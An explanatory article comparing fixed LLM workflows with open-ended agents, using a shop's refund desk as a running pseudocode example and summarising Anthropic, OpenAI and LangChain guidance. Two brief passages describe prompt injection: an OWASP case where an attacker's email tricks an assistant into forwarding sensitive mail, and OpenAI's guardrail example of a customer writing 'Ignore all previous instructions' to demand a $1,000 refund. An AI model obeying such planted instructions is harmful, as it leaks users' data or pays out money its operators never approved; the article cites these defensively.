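# Fixed workflows versus open-ended autonomous agents as a design choice

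## What separates a fixed workflow from an open-ended agent?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. Many of the jobs companies want it to do take several steps. To deal with a customer's complaint, for example, the software may have to read the message, find the order, check a policy, issue a refund and write an answer. In a fixed workflow, developers write the order of the steps in code and call the model only at set points. In an open-ended agent, they give the model a goal and some tools and let it choose each step as it goes. In December 2024 the AI company Anthropic advised developers to start with the simplest design that works, and developers have argued about which design to use ever since. The choice affects what a system costs, how often it gets the job right, how developers can test it and how much harm it can do.

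### Calls, tools, context and control flow

In a language model call, software sends text to the model and gets text back. The model remembers nothing between calls, so the software has to send everything relevant each time. The context window limits how much text the model can refer to while it writes, including the reply in progress. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A window of 200,000 tokens holds about 500 pages, and Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million tokens for the company's newest models.

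A model needs a tool to issue a refund. A tool is a function in the surrounding software, such as a database search or a payment. The developer tells the model what each tool does and what inputs it takes. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model writes a structured request, such as `look_up_order(4471)`, but never runs anything itself. Ordinary code runs the function, and the result goes into the context window for the next call. In both designs, therefore, a model's request takes effect only when other code carries it out.

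Control flow is the set of rules that determine which step runs next. In a conventional program, these rules are the "if" statements and loops that a programmer wrote in advance.

The most widely cited distinction between the two designs comes from Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 article by the engineers Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang. The article calls both designs "agentic systems". It defines workflows as "systems where LLMs and tools are orchestrated through predefined code paths" and agents as "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". LLM is short for large language model. The difference is whether a developer decided the next step beforehand in code or the model decides it while the system is running.

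*Workflow vs. Agent*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, explains that a loop does not make a system an agent, though people often assume it does. A workflow can also loop, for instance by redrafting a text until it passes a check, and it remains a workflow as long as a developer wrote both the loop and the condition that ends it.

### One refund request, built twice

Refunds are a good example because Anthropic and OpenAI have used them to illustrate both fixed workflows and open-ended agents. Anthropic uses refund requests to illustrate routing, one of its workflow patterns, and in the same article calls customer support a natural fit for more open-ended agents. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* names refund approval as a job for an agent.

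Suppose a shop refunds an order automatically if it is at most 30 days old and cost at most 100 dollars, and leaves every other refund to a member of staff. The customer fills in a form with an order number and a message. As a fixed workflow, the system might look like this:

```
label = model("Answer with one word: refund, order_question or other.", message)
order = look_up_order(order_number)

if label == "refund" and order.age_in_days <= 30 and order.price <= 100:
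    pay_refund(order)
    outcome = "refund approved"
else if label == "refund":
    send_to_person(message, order)
    outcome = "a member of staff will decide on the refund"
else if label == "order_question":
    outcome = order.status
else:
    send_to_person(message, order)
    outcome = "a member of staff will answer"

reply = model("Write a reply that reports this outcome.", message, outcome)
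send(reply)
```

The model sorts the message at the start and drafts the reply at the end. Code does everything in between, including the test of age and price. Anyone who can read the code can list the four possible paths (refund approved, refund sent to a person, order question, other) before the first customer writes in. If the model returns a label that isn't one of the sorting options, the message goes down the "other" path and a person handles it.

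Here is the same job as an open-ended agent:

```
tools   = [look_up_order, list_past_orders, track_parcel, pay_refund, send_to_person]
context = [refund_policy, order_number, message]
calls   = 0

repeat:
    answer = model(context, tools)
    if answer has no tool request:
        send(answer)
        stop
    if calls == 10:
        send_to_person(message)
        stop
    result  = run(answer.tool_request)
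    context = context + answer + result
    calls   = calls + 1
```

This code has no separate branches for refunds and order questions. It would run a travel desk equally well if someone swapped the tools and the policy. On each pass, the model reads everything so far and either requests a tool or writes the final reply. The run ends only when the model replies without requesting a tool or reaches the limit of ten tool calls. Developers call the software that runs this loop the harness, and they can write their own or use an existing one. OpenAI's developer documentation describes one version that OpenAI hosts and another that runs inside the customer's application. The model picks the steps in both, so both are open-ended agents regardless of where the loop runs.

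Suppose a customer writes that her kettle has not arrived, and that she wants her money back if it won't come by Friday. The workflow has to pick one label. If the model outputs "refund", and the order is recent and cheap, the code refunds her even though the kettle may already be out for delivery. If it outputs "order_question", she gets a delivery status and no reply about the refund. A developer can fix this by adding a label and a branch, which gives the system a fifth path. The agent could handle the message without a new branch. It could look up the order, track the parcel, find that delivery is due on Thursday, and reply with the date and an offer to refund her if the parcel is late. But it could also refund her immediately, or refund 400 dollars on a six-month-old order. Nothing in the loop prevents either, because the shop's rule is now a sentence in the context window instead of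 a line of code.

### A matter of degree

Even in the workflow, the model partly controls what happens next, because its one-word label selects the branch. Under Anthropic's definition the system is still a workflow, because a developer defined every path it can take. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building such systems, defines agents more broadly. In *What is an agent?*, from June 2024, its chief executive Harrison Chase defined an agent as a system that "uses an LLM to decide the control flow of an application". He acknowledged that a model choosing between two paths would meet this definition, and that hardly anyone means that by "agent".

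Chase avoided the yes-or-no question, an approach he credited to the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng. Ng had argued for it that month in the opening letter of *Apple's Gen AI Strategy, Stability's Copyright-Clear Audio Generator, International Safety Agreements*, an issue of his newsletter The Batch. He wrote that a model prompted once is clearly not an agent, and a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps clearly is, but there is a gray zone between them. He preferred the adjective "agentic" because a system can be more or less agentic. He chose it partly to keep the new field open to a wide range of work. He credited some of machine learning's success to that kind of openness, whereas some statistics departments had once dismissed machine learning as not really statistics. He also liked the word because mainly technical people used it at the time, so it was a fair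 sign that an article wasn't marketing. The word had lost that advantage by the time Lassiter and Bent (2026) complained in *Defining AI Agents* that academics, companies and the public used "agent" and "agentic AI" without clearly distinguishing them.

*What is an AI agent?* (Ou, 2026), also from LangChain, distinguishes three decisions: what each step outputs, which step comes next, and which steps are available at all. The more of these the model makes, the more agentic the system is. The comparison below shows who makes each decision in the refund desk and in a more extreme system.

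| | Output of each step | Which step comes next | Which steps are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund workflow | Model for sorting and drafting, code for the rest | Code, using the model's label | Developer |
| Refund agent | Model writes the requests and the reply, tools return the results | Model | Developer |
| Agent that writes its own tools | Mostly the model | Model | Model |

Ou sorts systems into six levels: plain code, a single model call, a chain of calls, a router, a state machine and an autonomous agent. The refund workflow is a router. The refund agent is a state machine, because LangChain classifies a system that way once the model decides whether to continue or finish. The top level is for systems that build tools and remember them, like Voyager, a research agent that learned skills in Minecraft and reused them later. Many of the systems Anthropic calls agents are therefore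 one level below what LangChain calls an autonomous agent.

Real products also mix the designs. Chase (2025), in *How to think about agent frameworks*, wrote that nearly all the agentic systems his company, LangChain, sees in production combine workflows and agents. LangChain has a stake in this claim because it makes a framework for building such systems, but the claim is easy to believe. The refund desk, for example, could keep the code for simple refunds and hand only the awkward messages to an agent. Hugging Face gives nearly the same example.

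Some systems are hard to classify even when how they work is fully known. For example, a model may write a complete plan that ordinary software then executes without deviation. Hugging Face treats this as a workflow written by a model, and as an agent only if the model can revise the plan partway through. That seems right if the test is what decides the next step at run time, though it means a system can be a workflow even if no human saw its steps beforehand.

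### OpenAI's different vocabulary

OpenAI uses both words differently from Anthropic. Its guide defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and a workflow as "a sequence of steps that must be executed to meet the user's goal". The workflow is the user's job, such as booking a table or settling a complaint, and the agent carries it out. The refund request is therefore a workflow in OpenAI's sense, whichever of the two programs handles it. OpenAI can also write that an agent manages a workflow, which sounds contradictory to readers used to Anthropic's terms.

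Chase found OpenAI's definition of an agent too vague to be useful in practice, but he noticed that the details beneath it describe the same thing Anthropic does, a model calling tools in a loop. OpenAI's guide is stricter than its one-line definition and excludes applications that contain a model but don't let it control how the job proceeds, such as simple chatbots and sentiment classifiers. By that test, the refund workflow isn't an agent for OpenAI either, and the two companies draw the line in much the same place despite using different terms.

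Lassiter and Bent found no accepted definition of an AI agent in 2026, and they point out that researchers may test very different systems under that name. A result about "agents" may therefore concern a loop like the one above or a model that makes a single tool call. Lassiter and Bent propose assessing a system on five dimensions: how it interacts with its environment, how it learns, how far it works without outside guidance, how it pursues goals, and how consistent it stays over time.

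### Permissions, supervision and the number of models

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, distinguishes an agent's "autonomy" from its "action-space". Autonomy is how far the agent can decide when and how to act. Action-space is the range of actions it may take, which depends mainly on its tools and on whether they can change data or only read it. Removing `pay_refund` from the refund agent's tools stops it from moving money, but the model still chooses every step. If `pay_refund` instead enforces the 30-day and 100-dollar test, the agent can pay only the refunds that the workflow would have paid. Conversely, a workflow with four fixed paths may log in to the order database with an account that can delete every record.

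Confusingly, "autonomy" can also mean how little human supervision a system has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks systems by the user's role, in five levels that run from an operator, who directs the work, to an observer, who can only watch and press an emergency stop. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which builds on this scale, stresses that supervision and the range of tools vary independently. A system may run unsupervised with only a few tools, or keep stopping to ask for permission despite having many. Control over the steps can vary separately from both. For example, the refund workflow pays customers with no human involved, while a developer could make the refund agent wait for a manager's approval before each payment.

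Restricting a system's permissions or requiring a user's approval doesn't have to change who chooses the next step. For example, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, published by OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogues software vulnerabilities, describes an assistant that summarises a user's email. An attacker sends a message that tricks the model into forwarding sensitive mail. OWASP lists three remedies: giving the assistant a tool that can only read mail, logging in to the mail service with read-only rights, or making the user press "send" on every draft.

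The number of models also doesn't show whether a system is a workflow or an agent, though it is often taken as a clue. A blog post by the developer Simon Willison, which praises Anthropic's article *Building effective agents* and shares its title, describes workflows as systems in which "multiple LLMs" work together in predefined patterns. Anthropic's definition doesn't require more than one. Both calls in the refund workflow can go to the same model, and it would still be a workflow if it made only one call. Adding models or agents doesn't necessarily make a system more open-ended. IMDA describes an arrangement in which several agents work one after another, each taking the previous one's output. If a developer fixed that order, the arrangement as a whole is a workflow, even if each agent chooses its own steps.

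## How do the common workflow patterns and the agent loop run?

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes five workflow patterns. The simplest runs model calls in a fixed order, and the other four add branches, simultaneous calls, delegated subtasks and repeated checking. Anthropic published sample code for all five the same month. The samples are for teaching, not production, and some of the printed runs contain mistakes that show where a pattern fails.

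### Prompt chaining

A prompt chain takes a text and a list of prompts. Each model call works on the previous call's output, and the last output is the result. A developer can add a gate, a check that must pass before the next step runs. In one of Anthropic's examples, one call writes an outline, a gate checks it against set criteria, and another call writes the document. The chain takes longer than a single call, but each call handles an easier task and is more likely to get it right.

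Chaining suits jobs whose stages are known in advance. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) describes a system that assigns customs codes to goods. Its stages follow the tariff's structure (chapter, heading, subheading), so the model doesn't have to work out their order.

The weakness is that later steps inherit early mistakes. Anthropic's *Basic workflows* (2024) runs a four-step chain that turns a quarterly business report into a sorted table. The report lists the cost of acquiring a new user as $43. The second prompt instructs the model to convert figures to percentages where possible and to decimals otherwise, and the model changes "$43" to "43.0". The finished table lists 43.0 between revenue growth of 45% and an operating margin of 34%. No later step could restore the dollar sign, because each call receives only the previous call's output. The sample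 has no gates, but one that checked whether every dollar amount still had its dollar sign would have caught the error.

The refund workflow is partly a chain, since its last call drafts a reply from the outcome of the earlier steps. The reply then goes straight to the customer. A gate could compare every amount and date in the draft with the order record and send mismatches to a member of staff. It wouldn't catch a reply that was rude or ignored half of the customer's message.

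### Routing

In routing, a model assigns each input to a category, and code sends it down the branch for that category. The refund workflow does this with its three labels. The pattern works when the inputs fall into distinct kinds that need different treatment and a classifier can tell them apart. Developers can also route by difficulty, sending easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard questions to a stronger one.

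Anthropic's sample router chooses among four support teams: billing, technical, account and product. The model explains its choice and names a team, and code looks up that team's prompt in a fixed list. If the model names a team that isn't on the list, the program stops with an error, so someone will notice. But there is no error when the model picks the wrong team from the list. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns of such silent failures in a related design, where a router passes events between agents.

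One customer in the sample asks how to export data to Excel. The model picks the technical team, although the product team's prompt covers explaining features and linking to documentation. The next call then writes ten steps through the product's menus, stated as fact, although it has no documentation to take them from. Anthropic's *Ticket routing* ties accuracy directly to how well the developer has defined the categories, and here two of them overlap. The refund workflow had the same problem with the message about the late kettle, which was both a refund request and an order question.

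### Parallelization

Parallelization sends out several calls at once and combines the results in code. Its two forms are sectioning, in which each call does a different part of the job, and voting, in which several calls do the same job and code compares their answers. In *Building Effective Agents with Spring AI (Part 1)*, Tzolov (2025) rebuilt the five patterns for a Java toolkit and recommended parallelization for large numbers of similar but independent items.

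The refund desk could use sectioning, with one call screening each message for abuse while another labels the message. Anthropic reports that a separate screening call tends to work better than one call that both screens and answers.

It could use voting to decide whether a message is a refund request at all. Suppose a single call wrongly labels 10% of other messages as refund requests, and recognises 90% of real ones. With three calls whose errors are independent, the results depend on how many votes the code requires:

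| Rule | Other messages labelled "refund" | Real refund requests recognised |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 10% | 90% |
| Two of three agree | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| All three agree | 0.1% | 72.9% |

A shop that fears wrong payments might choose the last rule and accept that staff will handle more than a quarter of the real requests. The actual gains would probably be smaller, because the same model reading the same message is likely to repeat its mistake. Giving each call a different prompt may help.

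Parallel calls can't build on each other's work, so the pattern fails when one part of a job depends on another. It also fails when the answers conflict and there is no rule for resolving them. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) advises developers to choose a rule before they build anything, such as taking a majority vote or deferring to the most specialised agent.

### Orchestrator-workers

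In the orchestrator-workers pattern, a model call, the orchestrator, reads the job and writes a list of subtasks. Code starts a separate worker call for each subtask, and a final call usually merges the results. Unlike in sectioning, which looks similar on a diagram, the developer doesn't choose the subtasks beforehand. Anthropic recommends this pattern for jobs such as changes to a large program, where the number of files to edit depends on the request.

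Suppose a customer writes about a late kettle, a double charge for a toaster, and a lamp whose switch broke under warranty. A router would have to pick one label for the whole message, but an orchestrator could split it into three subtasks. The system would then make five model calls: one to plan, one for each subtask, and one to merge the answers into a single reply.

Anthropic's *Orchestrator workers* (2024) shows how this can go wrong. The job is to describe an eco-friendly water bottle, and the developer supplies "plastic-free" as a key feature. The orchestrator assigns three versions of the text. One worker describes a stainless steel bottle with a recycled plastic cap, and another describes one made entirely from recycled ocean plastic. One cause is that the workers have no access to each other's drafts. A simpler cause is that neither the orchestrator's prompt nor the workers' prompt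 has a slot for the key features, so "plastic-free" never reaches any model.

Information can get lost even when the prompts are right. If one worker finds something that another needs, the finding has to pass through the orchestrator, and Anthropic's guide to coordination patterns warns that details often disappear after several handoffs. The handoffs also add cost, which Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* attributes to repeated context, messages between agents and summaries.

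### Evaluator-optimizer

In this pattern, one model call writes a draft and another judges it. If the draft fails, the first call runs again with the feedback, and this repeats until a draft passes. The pattern needs clear criteria and drafts that improve with feedback. Anthropic recommends using ordinary software instead of a model to check drafts where possible.

The loop in Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024) has no limit on rounds and ends only when the evaluating call returns "PASS". The prompt sets a strict standard, allowing a draft to pass only if the model has no further suggestions. In the example, the evaluation describes a short piece of code as correct and efficient, but the loop still continues for another round because the evaluation calls for error handling and documentation.

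A vague instruction causes the opposite problem. A model that has to check only whether a draft is "good" will approve nearly anything, according to Anthropic's guide to coordination patterns. The drafts can also go back and forth without getting better. Anthropic recommends a maximum number of rounds and a fallback for when the system reaches it. For the replies at the refund desk, that might look like this:

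```
draft  = model("Write a reply that reports this outcome.", message, outcome)
checks = 0

repeat:
    verdict, feedback = model("Does the reply match the outcome
                               and answer every question?",
                              message, outcome, draft)
    checks = checks + 1
    if verdict == "pass":
        send(draft)
        stop
    if checks == 3:
        send_to_person(message, order, draft)
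        stop
    draft = model("Rewrite the reply using this feedback.", draft, feedback)
```

Each reply now takes two to six model calls. The developer set that range, and the model's verdicts determine how many calls a given run makes.

### The agent loop

The refund agent might handle the late kettle in three passes through its loop. On the first, the model outputs the call `look_up_order(4471)`, and the harness adds the result to the context. On the second, the model outputs a call to track the parcel, and on the third it writes the reply.

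*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The context grows with every pass, and when it approaches the model's limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, similarly summarises older messages, and Anthropic warns that instructions from early in a conversation may not survive. The refund agent could lose its instruction about the 100-dollar limit this way. Anthropic's remedy is to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness adds to every request.

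Developers often call this agent loop the ReAct loop, after a method that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested on Google's PaLM-540B model. The researchers gave the model a few human-written examples that alternated between reasoning, an action and the action's result. For questions about facts, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. It judged 60.9% of claims correctly on the fact-checking test Fever, against 56.3% when it reasoned without tools. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several Wikipedia passages, it did slightly worse with tools (27.4% against 29.4%). In a sample of the HotpotQA failures that the researchers read, nearly half were reasoning errors, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action, and 23% came from searches that found nothing useful.

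*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed the model's success with ReAct on sequential decision tasks, such as those in the text game ALFWorld, to worked examples that closely resembled the test problems rather than to the mixing of reasoning with action. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a way of writing prompts, but it matters less for the loop as a way of organising software, which Codex and Claude Code both use.

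### How the loop stops

The run ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, even if the task is unfinished. Bolin notes that this last message may also be a question for the user.

Harnesses therefore add limits of their own. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code repairs a failing program in four passes: it runs the tests, reads two files, edits one and reruns the tests, then reports the result. With a limit of two passes, the run would have ended before the edit. Developers can also cap spending, though a run may exceed the cap by the cost of one response, because that cost is known only after the response arrives. Strands Agents, another framework, also has a token limit and a way to cancel a run from outside. Limits are hard to compare across products, partly because companies define "turn" differently. In Anthropic's harness, a turn is one pass through the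 loop, while in Codex it is everything between the user's message and the final reply.

A limit can also interrupt a job at a bad moment. The refund agent in the previous section hands over to a person after ten tool calls, but passes on only the customer's message. If one of those calls was `pay_refund`, the person wouldn't know and could pay the refund again.

Another option is to have a second model decide whether the work is done. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes a Claude Code command that works this way. The user states a goal, such as a certain score on a web-page speed test, and an evaluator model checks whether the agent has met it each time the agent tries to stop. If not, the agent goes back to work, up to a number of tries that the user sets. This applies the evaluator-optimizer pattern to an open-ended agent.

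### A graph and a policy

Researchers usually describe a workflow as a graph, meaning a set of points (nodes) joined by connections (edges). *AgentSwift* (2025) writes this as W = (N, E), where N is the set of nodes and E the set of edges that fix the order of execution. Each node is a model call with four settings:

Nᵢ = (Mᵢ, Pᵢ, τᵢ, Fᵢ)

M is the model, P the prompt, τ the temperature (how random the model's choice of words is) and F the output format. The refund workflow has two such nodes, one that sorts the message and one that drafts the reply. The test of age and price is part of the edges between them. *AgentSwift* follows the definition in *AFlow* (2024), which writes its edges as code because code can express every kind of connection a workflow might need.

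In other definitions, ordinary code has its own nodes. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) uses such a definition for visual tools such as Dify and n8n, where users build a workflow by connecting boxes on a screen. Separate code nodes make it easier to see what happens between a model's output and its effect on the world. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of n8n workflows, distinguishes output that triggers an action directly, output that must first pass a condition in code, and output that a person must approve. A single system can contain more than one of these, as in the refund workflow, where the payment has to pass a condition but the reply goes out directly.

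An agent is easier to describe as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action given everything so far. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) writes this as π(aₜ | hₜ), where aₜ is the action at step t and hₜ is the history up to then. (The paper's history also includes rewards, which matter for training, but the refund agent has none.) For the late kettle, h₀ is the policy document, the order number and the message, and a₀ is the request to look up the order. Yao and colleagues also counted written reasoning as an action. It changes the history, and therefore the model's later choices, but nothing outside the context.

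The probability of a whole run is then a product over its steps:

P(run) = π(a₀ | h₀) · P(o₁ | h₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | h₁) · P(o₂ | h₁, a₁) · …

Here o₁ is the result of the first tool call, o₂ is the result of the second, and so on. The developer chooses h₀, the tools and the limits. The o terms depend on the world, such as where the parcel is, and the π terms depend on the model. Li and colleagues identify π with the model's internal parameters, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads an "if" statement.

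This is why the loop is easy to code but its behaviour is hard to describe. One could also draw the refund agent as a graph, with a model node, a tool node, an edge back to the model and an exit. The graph would be accurate, but it would be the same for every agent with this loop, so it is very little help in predicting what any of them will do.

### Ranking the designs by what the model decides

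Anthropic classifies all five patterns as workflows, but in three of them the model's output also determines which steps run or how many times they run. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026), a survey of workflow research, distinguishes the template a developer writes from the graph a particular run produces. For a prompt chain, the two are the same. A router selects one of the branches already in the template. An orchestrator adds nodes during the run, because the workers don't exist until it has listed the subtasks. An evaluator determines how many times the loop repeats.

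The table ranks the five patterns and the open-ended agent by how much control the model has, from least to most. It describes each pattern in its basic form. Anthropic assumes that any model call may also use tools, and a pattern with such calls would give the model more control.

| Design | Content | Branch | Number of rounds | Subtasks | Tools | When the job is done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
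| Prompt chaining | Model | Code | Code | Code | Code | Code |
| Parallelization | Model | Code | Code | Code | Code | Code |
| Routing | Model | Model, from a list | Code | Code | Code | Code |
| Evaluator-optimizer | Model | Code | Model, up to any cap | Code | Code | Code |
| Orchestrator-workers | Model | Code | Code | Model | Code | Code |
| Open-ended agent | Model | Model | Model, up to any cap | Model | Model, from a list | Model, up to any cap |

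Chaining and parallelization are tied. The order of the next three is a judgment, because in each the model makes one decision beyond the content. A router can only choose among branches that someone wrote. An evaluator only answers yes or no, but without a cap on the number of rounds it can keep the system running indefinitely. An orchestrator writes its subtasks in free text, so it can start work that no developer thought of. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) introduced a feature that goes further, in which Claude Code writes the orchestration code itself.

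The biggest jump is from the orchestrator to the agent, which takes over the decisions in nearly every column at once. But *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) divides an agent's high-level decisions more finely, into ten, and treats each as something a developer can delegate separately. The ten include choosing a tool, choosing what to look at next, judging whether there is enough information to proceed, and checking a finished result.

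Ranking the designs by the user's role can give quite a different order. At the lowest of the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the user plans and the agent helps on request, for instance by summarising a report. A prompt chain that runs unattended overnight involves the user much less, even though its model makes the fewest decisions of any design in the table.

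## What did Anthropic and OpenAI advise, and for what reasons?

In *Building effective agents* (Anthropic, 19 December 2024), Schluntz and Zhang described the designs roughly in order of complexity, from a single model call to an open-ended agent, and advised developers to choose the simplest one that does the job. OpenAI's guide, published in April 2025, gave similar advice but started from a different question.

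### Start with a single call

Anthropic wrote that one well-prepared call to a language model is usually enough for many applications. The developer can improve that call with a few examples of good answers and with retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. If a customer asks how long she has to return a lamp, the shop's software can find the returns policy, attach it to her question and call the model once. A shop that only gets questions like this doesn't need an agentic system.

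When one model call isn't enough, Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, because workflows are predictable and consistent. It recommends agents for tasks that need flexibility and decisions by the model at scale. It also treats agents as the more complex option and tells developers to add complexity "only when it demonstrably improves outcomes". This implies that developers should try a workflow before an agent, though Anthropic never says so outright.

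"Simple" in Anthropic's advice must refer to what a system may do once it is running, rather than to the length of its code, since Anthropic also notes that agents are often straightforward to program. A developer who judged simplicity by lines of code could choose an agent and wrongly believe they were following Anthropic's advice.

The word "demonstrably" also implies testing, because without a test the shop wouldn't know whether it had a reason to switch to an agent. Suppose the shop runs 200 old messages through its workflow, which handles 190 of them correctly. An agent could then improve on at most ten messages, and it might get some of the other 190 wrong.

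### When Anthropic recommends an agent

Anthropic's article gives conditions for using agents, though readers sometimes take it as advice to avoid them. It recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps or write a fixed path. The developer also needs some trust in the model's decisions, because the model may run for many turns.

The article names customer support and coding as promising uses. Both combine conversation with action and have clear measures of success. A support agent can look up orders and issue refunds during a conversation, and the company can count how many problems it resolved. A coding agent can run automated tests, see what failed and try again. Anthropic reported that its own agents could solve tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in public software projects, from a written description alone. It still wanted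 people to review the results, because code can pass its tests and still be wrong for the larger system.

The article also has an appendix on designing tools, which suggests that Anthropic was not arguing against agents. While building its SWE-bench agent, Anthropic spent more time on the tools than on the overall prompt. After moving to another folder, the model kept making mistakes with file locations given relative to the current folder. Anthropic changed the tool to require the full location every time, and the mistakes stopped.

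Zhang (2025) put more weight on money in the conference talk *How We Build Effective Agents*. Zhang said an agent makes sense when a task is ambiguous, hard to write down as a decision tree, and valuable enough to pay for the model's exploration. Otherwise, a workflow usually gives better control of costs. For example, a shop with thousands of ten-dollar refunds has little to spend on each one, while a fault in its payment system could justify hundreds of model calls. Zhang also advised developers to consider the model's ability, the risk of the task and how easily someone can verify the result, so a task's value alone isn't enough to justify an agent.

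Anthropic kept the distinction in a later eBook with nearly the same title, *Building Effective AI Agents*. The eBook recommends agents for complex operations whose exact steps nobody can determine beforehand, such as responding to incidents, analysing data and signing up new customers.

### Cost, compounding errors and debugging

The 2024 article's reasons are mostly about engineering, though people also cite it as a safety document. Anthropic explains that agentic systems often get better results but are slower and more expensive, and that agents in particular bring higher costs and "the potential for compounding errors".

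The article has no numbers for compounding, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a system gets each step right 98% of the time, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the run. The chance of success over n steps is then 0.98ⁿ:

- 5 steps: about 90%
- 30 steps: about 55%

A prompt chain has the same problem, but its developer knows n and can keep it small. In an agent, n depends on what the model does. The calculation is too pessimistic for agents that notice their mistakes, which is why Anthropic wants an agent to get "ground truth" from its environment at every step, such as the result of a tool call or code execution. A coding agent can learn from a failed test that something went wrong ten steps earlier. A refund agent that misreads the returns policy may get no such signal, because the payment will still go through.

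Anthropic is cautious about frameworks, the ready-made toolkits that developers use to build these systems, mainly because they can make debugging harder. They save work at the start, but they can hide the prompts and responses that a developer needs to see when something fails. They also make it tempting to add parts that the job doesn't need. Anthropic suggests sending requests to the model directly at first, because many of the patterns take only a few lines of code. It reports that wrong assumptions about how a framework works are a common source of errors among its customers.

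Anthropic's article has a few sentences on safety in about 2,800 words. It recommends guardrails and extensive testing in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage. For the refund agent, the sandbox could contain invented orders and a version of `pay_refund` that records each payment without moving any money. The article also mentions limiting the number of passes through the loop and pausing for human feedback. It doesn't discuss attackers who plant instructions in a message or compare how much harm the two designs can do, so the claim that workflows are safer needs other evidence.

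### "Dozens of teams"

Anthropic based the article on its work with "dozens of teams" in various industries and on agents it had built. It reported that the most successful teams used simple patterns that they could combine, rather than complex frameworks or specialised libraries. It didn't name the teams, define success or publish any measurements.

That observation compares simple patterns with complex frameworks, not workflows with agents, and an agent written as a short loop would count as simple. So even if Anthropic was right about its customers, the preference for a workflow over an agent would depend on the arguments about cost, errors and predictability.

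The pattern Anthropic saw could also arise because teams with easy jobs can get by with simple designs and are more likely to succeed, so the designs may deserve less credit than they seem to. A controlled comparison would give several designs the same job. Still, Anthropic had seen far more projects than most developers ever will, and its advice takes little effort to follow. If a team starts with a simple version and finds it inadequate, it can still use that version as a baseline for the next one.

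OpenAI relied on the same kind of evidence. It drew its guide from "numerous customer deployments" and published no success rates either.

### OpenAI's three criteria

Anthropic advises choosing mainly by whether someone can write down the steps in advance. OpenAI first asks whether conventional automation has already failed. In its guide's example of payment fraud, a rules engine checks each transaction against a list of rules, while an agent works more like an experienced investigator, who may notice something suspicious even when no rule has been broken.

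OpenAI tells developers to look for jobs that need complex judgment, depend on rules that have become too hard to maintain, or involve a lot of unstructured data, meaning ordinary language and documents rather than database fields. If a job doesn't clearly meet these criteria, "a deterministic solution may suffice", meaning a program that always gives the same output for the same input.

The criteria are good reasons to use a language model, but it's less clear that they are reasons to let the model choose the steps. A developer could also build a fixed workflow for each of OpenAI's own examples:

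| OpenAI's criterion | OpenAI's example | A possible fixed workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Complex decisions | Approving refunds | One model call judges unusual cases, and code enforces the payment limit |
| Rules that are hard to maintain | Reviewing a supplier's security | A chain of calls checks one requirement at a time |
| Unstructured data | Processing a home insurance claim | A model call copies the details into a form, and code compares them with the policy |

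These workflows would fail on some cases. A claim for water damage might need a plumber's report, then a question about the report, then a second look at the photographs, and nobody could know at the start how many rounds it would take. The reason for using an agent there is the one Anthropic gives, that the steps are unpredictable, and not that the claim arrived as a letter and some photographs. OpenAI mostly compares agents with conventional software, and its criteria leave out the design in between, in which a model reads and judges while code controls the order of the steps.

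### One agent before several

Like Anthropic, OpenAI advises starting small, but it applies this advice to the number of agents. It found that customers usually did better building up gradually than starting with a complex autonomous system. It generally recommends getting as much as possible out of a single agent before adding more, by giving that agent tools one at a time. This keeps the system easier to test and maintain, whereas extra agents add overhead.

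According to the guide, it may be time to split an agent up when its prompt has so many "if" conditions that it has become hard to extend, or when the model keeps choosing the wrong tool even after the developer has improved the tools' names and descriptions. The number of tools matters less than how similar they are. Some systems manage more than 15 distinct tools, while others struggle with fewer than ten overlapping ones. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), an article from October, has since given similar advice. It covers when to use fewer subagents, the helper agents that a main agent delegates to, and how to move their work back into the main loop.

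OpenAI recommends building the prototype with the most capable model for every task, measuring how well it works, and then trying smaller, cheaper models to see where they are good enough. If the prototype fails, a weak model is unlikely to be the cause, so the developer can look for the problem in the design. This advice is compatible with Anthropic's, because a developer can run a simple workflow on a very capable model.

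OpenAI's agents can also be less open-ended than the word "agent" suggests. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to turn existing operating procedures and support scripts into numbered instructions, with a specific action for each step and conditional steps for common exceptions. For the refund desk, a developer might instruct the model to ask for the order number, look up the order, and pass it to a member of staff if it is more than 30 days old. This is very nearly the refund workflow written in English, except that the model can skip a step or misread a condition and the loop will carry on.

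The guide also covers safety at greater length than Anthropic's article. Its eight-page section on guardrails gives the example of a customer who writes "Ignore all previous instructions" and demands a refund of $1,000. OpenAI recommends several layers of protection, including a risk rating for each tool based on whether its actions are reversible and how much money is involved. A high rating can make the system pause for a check before the tool runs. These measures are for developers who have already decided to build an agent, and risk is not among the three criteria for that decision.

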